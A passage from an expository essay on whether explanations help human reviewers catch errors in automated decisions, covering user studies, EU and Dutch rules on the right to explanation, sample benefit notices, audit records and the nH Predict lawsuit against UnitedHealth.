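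Agreement is also misleading, because reviewers can improve simply by copying software that is much more accurate than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help people who were much less accurate than the AI. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

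### Experiments before language-model explanations

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for the LSAT answers. Human experts wrote or marked some of these explanations.

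People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results beyond showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

Professional training did not prevent the problem in an experiment with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked each clinician to choose antidepressants for 17 invented patients. Five cases had no recommendation, and the other 12 had simulated recommendations, eight right and four wrong. Each recommendation came with either no explanation, an uninformative statement about diagnosis codes, four influential facts from the patient's history, or rules of thumb for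 prescribing. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best).

| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right recommendations, all kinds of support | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendations, all kinds of support | 0.299 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, influential facts | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, rules of thumb | 0.327 |

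Wrong recommendations clearly made the clinicians' choices worse, but right ones didn't significantly improve them. The score was lowest with the list of influential facts, the explanation most like SHAP's attributions, and was significantly lower than with no recommendation. The evidence that the list itself did harm is weaker, because chance could explain the difference between 0.262 and 0.298.

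An explanation can also affect whether reviewers override an output for reasons unrelated to whether the output is right. Schöffer's dissertation *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023), based partly on work with Maria De-Arteaga, examined software that used short biographies to predict whether someone was a professor or a teacher. People relied on the software differently depending on whether the explanation revealed that it used sensitive information such as gender, and this moved the fairness of their decisions in opposite directions. A reviewer who sees that the software uses gender has a good reason to object, but still doesn't know whether this particular person is a professor. According to Mishra and colleagues' review of this research, explanations make people follow advice more often without helping them separate right advice from wrong.

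The most encouraging result comes from a Siemens electronics factory, where Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers inspect 200 product images each for defects (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*). All of them saw a quality score from an AI and a picture of a faultless product. Some also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. Workers with heatmaps took no longer than the others, but they followed 98.6% of the accurate predictions, compared with 93.5%, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4%.

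The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions and the accuracy on those without, was 79.1% for radiologists without heatmaps and 83.8% for those with them. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would conclude that heatmaps had worked as well as they did in the factory.

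### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod and colleagues tested the effect on high-school graduates who had studied science but would struggle to solve problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The experiment had five groups of 25 people:

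| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments both persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for reasoning text. With the full reasoning text, participants accepted many more right answers than before and about as many wrong ones, which is an improvement. Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a gap of 7 points. The experiment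 justifies testing two-sided explanations further, but it doesn't establish that they work.

Cohen and colleagues got very different results from two tasks. Each group had 20 people, and 60% of the AI's answers were right. On visual puzzles, participants who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

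For LSAT questions, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 had a much larger effect. Participants who read them agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Those who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 72.5% for participants who read the ChatGPT-5 explanations, 55.5% for those who read the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and 60% for the AI alone.

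This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model's explanation can help people both follow and correct the model. But the groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a copying mistake, so the gain in accuracy is better supported than the gain in catching errors. The puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the contrast between the two tasks may partly reflect better writing.

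More detail can even be harmful. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its technical data. These participants followed right advice more often but overrode only 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who saw a single verdict. They were evidently reassured when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had made the overall advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. An office that displays several scores from the same supplier could falsely reassure its reviewers in the same way.

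### What seems to make the difference

The experiments that report both rates, or something close to them, show how much the effect varies:

| Experiment and explanation | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory heatmaps | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-ray heatmaps | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues, text about car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
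| Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues, text about LSAT questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

In the LSAT experiment, all five explanations made people follow correct outputs more often, but only two helped them catch wrong ones. Catching a wrong output meant rejecting it and choosing the right answer.

Explanations probably help reviewers less when they take a lot of effort to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many won't bother. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. When the mazes were easy, people accepted wrong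 answers equally often with and without explanations. When the mazes were harder, explanations reduced overreliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

This fits the factory result. The heatmap showed workers where to look, and in a few seconds they could compare that spot with the picture of a faultless product. An X-ray heatmap also shows where to look, but the hard part of the job is still deciding whether a shadow is a lesion.

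The effort of checking an explanation only partly explains whether it helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that in reading comprehension, checking an explanation takes about as much effort as finding the answer, and the LSAT is fairly similar. That would account for Bansal and colleagues' result but not for the large gain with ChatGPT-5. An explanation may also help by exposing a mistake that the reviewer can recognise, such as a step that contradicts the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise emphasises that people need to be able to use the explanation to verify the answer. Participants who could not solve Palod and colleagues' exam problems had little to check an argument against.

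In the benefits office, the explanation "undeclared earnings: €900 in March, see payslip on page 3" is easy to check. If the payslip belongs to another person with the same name, the reviewer will probably notice. "Recent change of bank account" may be equally true and faithful, but confirming that the claimant changed banks does not help the reviewer judge whether she is entitled to the money.

Reviewers also need a reason to check whether a flag is right. If the office measures only how many files they close in a day, careful checking lowers their count, and they face no penalty for accepting a wrong flag. A better explanation can make checking quicker, but it can't make up for a target that leaves no time for it.

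### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Some researchers think the recommendation itself is the problem. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision software to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

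He gives two main reasons. A recommendation tends to fix people's attention on one answer, so they look for evidence that supports it and neglect the alternatives. A recommendation also fits badly with how experts work. They usually think of a few likely possibilities, then look for facts that would support or rule out each one. An ordinary explanation helps a doctor understand why the software chose a diagnosis, but the doctor needs to work out what is causing the patient's symptoms.

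In the benefits office, a reviewer might consider whether the claimant hid earnings or her employer reported the wrong dates. The software would show the evidence for and against each possibility, such as a tax record that lists earnings in April and a letter ending her job in March. Miller intends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough for people to explore the options. The office's 1,000 flags a year come to about four per working day, which a small team could probably manage.

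Building a tool that shows evidence for and against each option is easier than proving that it improves decisions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer diagnosis. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants' accounts of their decisions suggest that they used the evidence more often with this approach than with a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also noticed when two answers had similarly strong support. These are signs of better thinking, but they don't show how many errors people avoided.

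*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared evaluative AI with having no AI and with receiving both a recommendation and evidence. It found no significant improvement in performance. People had to request the evidence, and they made little use of it. Miller reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Prudence, but people may like having evidence available without looking at it.

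Two-sided explanations still come with a recommendation, so they test only part of Miller's proposal. Palod and colleagues' result is mildly favourable to them. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues with 50 people per group, highlighting the words for each side in a beer review reduced overreliance compared with highlighting the words for only one side, but led to worse decisions overall.

Reviewers at the benefits office see only flagged claims, so they know the software flagged every claim they review, even if the screen no longer recommends stopping the payment. To remove that signal, the office would have to mix in unflagged claims without marking which are which. This would take extra time, but it would also reveal some of the irregular claims that the model misses.

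### A test an office can run

An office can test whether explanations help reviewers by using closed files whose correct result is now known, for instance after a full investigation. Suppose it chooses 40 files, 20 flagged correctly and 20 flagged wrongly, and ten reviewers who have not handled them. Each reviewer judges all 40, with explanations for ten files of each kind. Five reviewers get explanations for one half of the files and the other five for the other half, so reviewers judge every file both with and without an explanation, but nobody judges the same file twice.

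The wrong flags should be real mistakes by the model, shown with the explanations the software produced for them. If staff invent the errors, odd-looking explanations may give the errors away. The files should include different kinds of error, such as mistaken identity, an outdated record and a score based on something irrelevant. Reviewers should have their normal amount of time, and nobody should tell them how many flags are wrong.

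The results might look like this:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All flags accepted | 60% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% |

With explanations, reviewers did not make more correct decisions, and they accepted ten more wrong flags. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that explanations raised acceptance from 60% to 70%. With so few judgments, these differences could be due to chance, so the office would need a larger test before drawing a firm conclusion.

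Half of this office's flags are wrong in ordinary work too. For an office whose model is right 95% of the time, the same set of files would be unusually difficult and could make reviewers more suspicious than they normally are. Comparing the two columns would still be useful, but that office shouldn't treat the figures as its everyday error rates.

A third version, in which reviewers see the file with no flag or recommendation, is worth adding. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians chose better drugs with no recommendation than with a wrong one, and comparing explanations alone would not have shown this. For a system like Miller's, which gives no recommendation to accept or reject, the office can instead count how many irregular claims reviewers stop and how many claimants wrongly lose their money.

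Before the test, the office should decide what result would justify using the explanations. A reviewer who accepts a wrong flag takes away someone's income, while one who rejects a correct flag costs the office money, and the office need not weigh these mistakes equally. The office should also examine the results separately for each kind of error in the flags. If explanations help reviewers catch mistaken identities but make them trust outdated records, showing the date of each record on screen may be a better remedy than removing the explanations.

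## Explaining the decision to the person affected

A reviewer who doubts an explanation can open the file or ask a colleague. The affected person usually has only the letter announcing the decision. She may want to use it to understand the result, find an error, contest the decision or do something differently next time, and each use calls for different information. A claimant whose benefit has stopped would need to know the following:

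| What she wants to do | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Understand the result | What the office decided, from what date, and the main reason |
| Find an error | The facts the office used, where they came from, and which documents it did not have |
| Contest the decision | The rule the office applied, who decided, and how and by when to object |
| Change what can be changed | Which fact would lead to a different result in future |

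An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. Telling a claimant "We can pay you again if you earn less than €500 a month" helps her plan, but it won't help her discover that the office has recorded another woman's wages in her file.

### How a result arose and whether it was right

Explaining how a result arose means giving its causes, while justifying it means giving reasons to think it is right. Suppose the software flagged a claim partly because the claimant had changed bank accounts. That helps explain why a reviewer opened her file, but it doesn't justify stopping her benefit. The justification has to come from the law and the facts, for example that nobody can receive the benefit for a month in which they earn more than €500, and that she earned €900 in April. The office could write this justification even if the reviewer had approved the flag without reading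 it, so a claimant who gets only the justification can't tell how the office reached its decision.

An accurate explanation can also reveal that a decision had no good justification. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) recounts a Finnish case in which a lender's software refused a man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A letter citing only "insufficient creditworthiness" would have hidden this from him.

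### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the EU, the main right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU clarified this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her a score and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, yet this information suggested that her credit was very good. The agency argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret.

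An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert said CK would need certain information to check the assessment, including the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and other scores the agency had calculated in the same way over a year. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

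The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex, and the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The judges added that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

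The phrase "actually applied" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because a clear and plausible account of a different calculation would not satisfy it. If the Vienna court confirms that the phone company received a different result from the one CK saw, the agency must explain how it reached the result the company received.

A company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or the privacy of other people in its data must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the affected person may see. The judges therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret. Under this ruling, an authority or court would also decide whether SCHUFA could withhold its factors and weights.

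This is a workable compromise, because someone with the power to demand the formula can check it even if CK never sees it. But it is slow, as the CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in Austria, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

The right also depends on Article 22. Claimants at the benefits office can therefore demand an explanation of the model if the reviewer approves every flag, but may lose that right if the reviewer examines each file. Even then, they can ask for their personal data, including any score about them, and administrative law may require the office to give reasons.

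### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

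Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help a claimant whose file a reviewer had examined. However, its wording covers the system's role and does not mention the system's logic. An office might comply by writing that software selected the claim and an official then made a decision based on an earnings record, without explaining why the software selected the claim.

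It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading people have had the right since that date.

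Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until 2 December 2027. It might also rely on the exemption for systems already in use. Until a court or regulator settles this, a claimant cannot safely rely on Article 86. An office has less reason to wait before explaining its decisions, because it will eventually need to write these explanations and many national laws already require it to give reasons.

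### The Dutch draft guidance

The CJEU left organisations to work out what a good explanation looks like. The Dutch data protection authority tried to help with draft guidance on 21 April 2026, which covers decisions under Article 22. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), it distinguishes two forms of explanation:

- **A general explanation** describes the process, the categories of personal data that the organisation may use and the overall weight of the factors. The organisation has to offer it without being asked, usually before the decision, for example when someone fills in an application form.
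- **A specific explanation** concerns one person's result. It contains the personal data that counted as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, and the connection between the data and the decision. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in this case and intermediate steps such as scores or categories. The organisation gives this explanation on request.

According to PPC Land, an organisation normally has one month to answer a request and can take up to two more in complex cases. If claimants have six weeks to object, someone who waits for a specific explanation may miss the deadline, so the office should put the most important parts of the explanation in the decision letter.

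The authority recommends presenting the information in layers, with the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data first, and further detail for anyone who wants it. It also advises against words such as "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear. In its example of a bad explanation, the lender tells an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, the lender tells him that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest effect.

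On counterfactuals, the authority seems to expect more than the CJEU did. It accepts that counterfactuals and methods such as SHAP are useful, but cites a study that found no available technique complete enough on its own for a person to check the decision. Organisations may therefore need to add other information. The two positions are compatible, because the CJEU also required that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. Someone told only that their claim would have passed with lower earnings learns nothing about the other 20 facts in the score.

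The authority is much stricter about opaque models, whose results no current technique can sufficiently explain. Before an organisation uses such a model for automated decisions, it has to establish whether it can meet its duty to explain them. If it can't, the sensible conclusion is that it should not use the model for those decisions.

An office would be wrong to present a language model's explanation of its own answer as the explanation that the GDPR requires. In the authority's example, a model asked for the square root of 9 outputs "3" with the explanation that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not describe how the system produced it.

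Organisations can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to prevent people from gaming the system, but they need a concrete reason and can't withhold everything. They must also tell the person that they have limited it and why. In the benefits office, describing exactly how the model weighs bank changes might help a fraudster avoid a check. That risk would not justify hiding the earnings figure, which comes from the claimant's employer and which an honest claimant needs.

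The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The authority intended to publish the guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, but no final version seems to have appeared by the end of November. The draft, which could still change, shows how the regulator interprets the law.

### Explaining the reviewer's judgment

These rules mostly concern what the software did. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, took a broader view in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, their guidance from 2020. They distinguish six types of explanation, which the benefits office could use as follows:

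| Type | What it explains | What a claimant might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | She earned too much in April |
| Responsibility | Who was involved and whom to ask for a review | An official's name and the appeals office's number |
| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | The earnings came from an employer's report |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias | How often the model wrongly flags people in different groups |
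| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | Half of all flags turn out to be wrong |
| Impact | How the organisation considers and monitors effects on people | What the office does for claimants left without income |

Few claimants would want all six in a letter. The rationale, the data and the person responsible matter most to someone who has just lost her benefit. The figures on fairness and performance are more useful on a public website, where a welfare adviser or journalist can examine them.

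If a person was meaningfully involved, the organisation should also explain how and why that person reached a judgment with the help of the AI's output. For example, the letter could state that the official compared the claimant's form with her employer's report and found nothing to explain the difference, rather than just "A member of staff reviewed your case". A good reason to require this detail is that the office cannot truthfully provide it if the reviewer approved the flag without reading it.

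### Telling the public that software is involved

People are unlikely to ask for an explanation of an automated decision if they don't know that software was involved. The organisation may not realise that it is making such decisions either, in which case it is unlikely to explain them. When the Dutch authority examined 29 debt collection agencies in 2026, it found that they used AI to estimate whether people would pay, sometimes with information from social media, according to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). The authority thought that some agencies might be making prohibited automated decisions without realising it, as Welingelichte Kringen's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports. It wants the agencies to tell debtors clearly how they use algorithms and what rights debtors have.

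From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by its Privacy Act to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must state the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions the program makes alone, and the kinds it only contributes to.

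This covers more than Article 22 in one respect, because it includes decisions in which a person takes part. It covers simple calculations as well as machine learning. But it doesn't entitle people to an explanation of their own cases. An agency running a scheme like Robodebt could probably comply by disclosing that a program uses tax records to calculate debts, without mentioning that it averages a year's income. The Robodebt royal commission's earlier recommendation was more useful. According to Mondaq, it called for departmental websites to explain in plain language how the automated process works.

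Australian agencies already had to publish information about how they make decisions under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked in October 2025 whether they did so for automated decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* covers 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Its staff searched each agency's website as an ordinary member of the public might, and looked at what each had published under the Act:

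| What the agency published | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that it used automated decision-making | 4 | 17% |
| Mentioned it without confirming use | 9 | 39% |
| Did not mention it | 10 | 43% |

The four agencies that disclosed their use did not make clear how they used it, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it.

Some of the 19 agencies may have had no automation to disclose, because an agency with authority to automate decisions doesn't necessarily use it. OAIC looked for outside evidence, such as media reports, rather than asking the agencies, and found that two of them were probably using automation. It could not tell whether the other 17, or 74% of all the agencies it reviewed, were doing so. That is still a poor result for a claimant, who would have no better way of finding out.

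### Two notices from the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office stops a claimant's payment for April and sends her this notice:

> Following an automated review, we have found a possible irregularity in your claim (risk score 74, INC_MATCH_2). Factors such as your income and account history may have contributed to this result. We have stopped your payment. You may be able to object.

The notice is polite and includes her score, but she can't tell which month or which income it refers to, so she can't check whether the office made a mistake. If she objects, she can say little more than that she did nothing wrong. She may not object at all, because the notice gives no deadline and doesn't make clear whether she can.

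An adequate notice might read:

> We have stopped your benefit for April because our records show that you earned €900 at Hill Street Bakery that month. You declared no earnings. Nobody can receive this benefit for a month in which they earn more than €500 (Benefits Act, section 12). The €900 comes from a report that the bakery sent to the tax office on 4 May. We do not have a payslip or a letter about the end of your job. Software selected your claim for a check because your form did not match the bakery's report and because you had recently changed bank accounts. Changing accounts is not a reason to stop your benefit. Our colleague A. Jansen compared your form with the report, found nothing to explain the difference, and made this decision on 12 May. If you did not work at the bakery in April, or earned €500 or less, you can send us a payslip or a letter from the bakery. If you cannot get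 one, you can phone us and we will ask the bakery. You can object free of charge until 23 June, even without documents, and a different official will then decide. You can also ask for a copy of your file.

With this notice, the claimant can check the €900 against what she knows. She may never have worked at the bakery, or she may have left in March and received her last wages late. If the wages were late, she can send the payslip and argue that the money belongs to March. She can also see what evidence would change the result and how much she may earn in future without losing a month's benefit.

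The notice also shows that A. Jansen stopped the payment without asking for a payslip, a weakness in the process that the claimant could fairly complain about. An office that does not want to admit this in a notice should ask for the payslip before it decides.

### Testing a notice on lay readers

Office staff are poor judges of whether a notice is clear, because they already know what it means. A better check is to give people outside the office the notice and a case file containing a planted error, and count how many find the error.

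Suppose 60 people with reading skills and backgrounds similar to those of the office's claimants take part. Half get the first notice and half get the second. Everyone also gets the same ten-page file and a short description of the claimant's circumstances, including that her job ended on 31 March, since a real claimant would know this. The file contains a March payslip for the same €900 that the bakery reported for April. The readers write down what, if anything, is wrong with the decision and what they would send to the office. A reader succeeds only by identifying that the €900 was reported for the wrong month, because a general complaint of unfairness would not help an appeals official much.

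Each reader should also judge a second case in which the decision is correct. Otherwise, a notice that made people object to everything would look like a success. The results might be:

| | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted error | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Objected to the correct decision | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Here the second notice helps readers find the error without making them much more likely to object to a correct decision. Because the groups are small, the true improvement could be from about 17 to 63 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise but good enough to choose between the notices.

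The office should repeat the test with other errors, such as another person's wages, a missing document or a misapplied rule. Readers will probably find the misapplied rule hardest to spot, because they don't know the law. If hardly anyone spots it, the office could add a worked example of the rule or the phone number of a free adviser. Some errors will remain invisible however well the office writes, because no reader could discover from one notice and one file that, for example, the model flags foreign claimants more often than others.

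### Who has to find the mistakes

Even with the better notice, 12 of the 30 readers in this example missed the error, although they had nothing else to worry about. A real claimant may be ill, in debt or unable to read the language well. *A Procedural Sedative* describes the right to an explanation as one of the most important remedies individuals have against AI, but such a remedy helps only people who know about it and can use it. Nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents surveyed did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026).

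One criticism of individual explanations is that they shift the work of finding errors onto the people least able to do it. Under Robodebt, an extreme case, people had to disprove debts that the agency had never properly established. A clear letter would have helped some of them but would not have made the arrangement fair. An office might also take a lack of objections as evidence that its decisions are right, when many claimants have given up.

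One reply is that organisations and auditors can do much of this work. An association complained about Uber on drivers' behalf, so they did not have to challenge the company individually. A class action led the Australian government to cancel Robodebt debts for people who had never objected. Regulators can also demand documents that a claimant could not get. For example, the amendments to the AI Act in a text from the Council of the EU (2026) allow the EU's AI Office to use its investigative powers after a complaint about a system it supervises.

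An audit can find repeated errors without waiting for anyone to complain. The careful reviewer in the benefits office stops 550 payments a year, 100 of them wrongly. If an auditor fully investigated a random 110 of the 550 cases, about 20 would be wrong. Suppose 12 of those 20 involved wages recorded in the wrong month. The office could then search all 550 cases for that mistake and expect to find about 60, including those of claimants who had never understood their letters.

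This reply is convincing for errors that follow a pattern, but weaker for unusual cases where only the claimant knows the decisive fact, such as that a private loan looked like income. Collective action is also slow. The complaint against Uber dates from 2020, and the fine came in 2026. An association can also compare its members' cases much more easily if their letters give specific reasons instead of mentioning only "irregular activity".

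The office can take on more of the burden itself. It can phone claimants who do not respond and follow up returned letters. It can also keep paying until the deadline for objections passes. In the careful reviewer's office, that would mean six more weeks of payments to 450 people who are not entitled to them, to protect 100 who are. The office may be able to recover some of that money later, but a claimant who misses her rent because of a wrong decision may lose her home.

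## Keeping records from which the judgment can be reconstructed

An auditor or appeals official who reopens a case months later must rely almost entirely on what the office wrote down. By then, the reviewer may have left or may misremember the case, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

A technical log automatically lists what the system did, while a record of judgment states what a person considered and why they decided as they did. For the claimant who lost her April benefit, the log might contain four lines: the model gave the claim a score of 74 on 8 May, A. Jansen opened the file at 10:00 on 12 May, Jansen selected "stop payment" at 10:09, and the software sent the notice at 10:10. These lines would be the same whether Jansen spent the nine minutes comparing the documents or chatting to a colleague with the file open. Logging every click would make the second case easier to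 spot, but it would not show why Jansen stopped the payment, because that reasoning did not take place in the software.

The office needs both the log and the reviewer's account. The log records details that few reviewers could recall, such as which version of the model was running on 8 May. It can also show that an account is false, for example when a reviewer gives a detailed reason for a file that was open for six seconds.

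Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Records have to connect the system's mechanical operation to people's understanding of it and to the decisions behind it. Structured logs are only one of the tools Kroll proposes, according to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022). In the benefits office, a log could show that the software flagged every score of 70 or more, but Kroll's account would also require a record of why a manager chose that threshold.

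Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that technical records can't give enough information about the human part of a process. An organisation also has to record what its staff do, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. They base their approach on English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an authority reached a decision rather than whether the result was right. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a judge may need other records to see what the authority considered.

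Even a complete trail does not show whether the decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that develop software, makes this point about standards that define traceability as the ability to establish how things relate. A trail could link the flag to Jansen and Jansen to the stop order without anyone having assessed whether one employer's report was reason enough to stop the payment, so someone has to read the record and judge whether the decision was justified.

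### The nH Predict lawsuit

The central question in an American lawsuit over the tool nH Predict is whether an approval reflects a judgment. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed the tool. Families of two deceased patients filed the case in 2023, according to the Becker's report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people. The plaintiffs allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and that the insurer wrongly refused to pay for care after hospital stays.

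The insurer's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the remaining legal claims depend on whether the insurer did what the documents stated.

UnitedHealth has identified the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims. Their names are evidence that physicians took part, but not that they weighed each patient's condition instead of confirming what the nH Predict tool suggested. The plaintiffs are therefore looking for other evidence of how the decisions were made. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and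 how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. It told the judge that thousands of employees were involved in issuing the notices that ended coverage.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In the dispute over documents, it objected that two of the plaintiffs' requests rested on a "faulty premise" about how it used the tool. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need in the facility and at home. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit has no merit, according to an earlier Becker's report, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

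The order cites a US Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the same increase could also have come from physicians using their own judgment to apply a stricter policy. No court has decided who is right. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

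Reading a random sample of the files would answer much of the question if each file contains the tool's estimate, the physician's own reasons and the time of each entry. Neither side can prove what the physician thought from files that contain only a physician's name and a standard phrase.

### One decision's record

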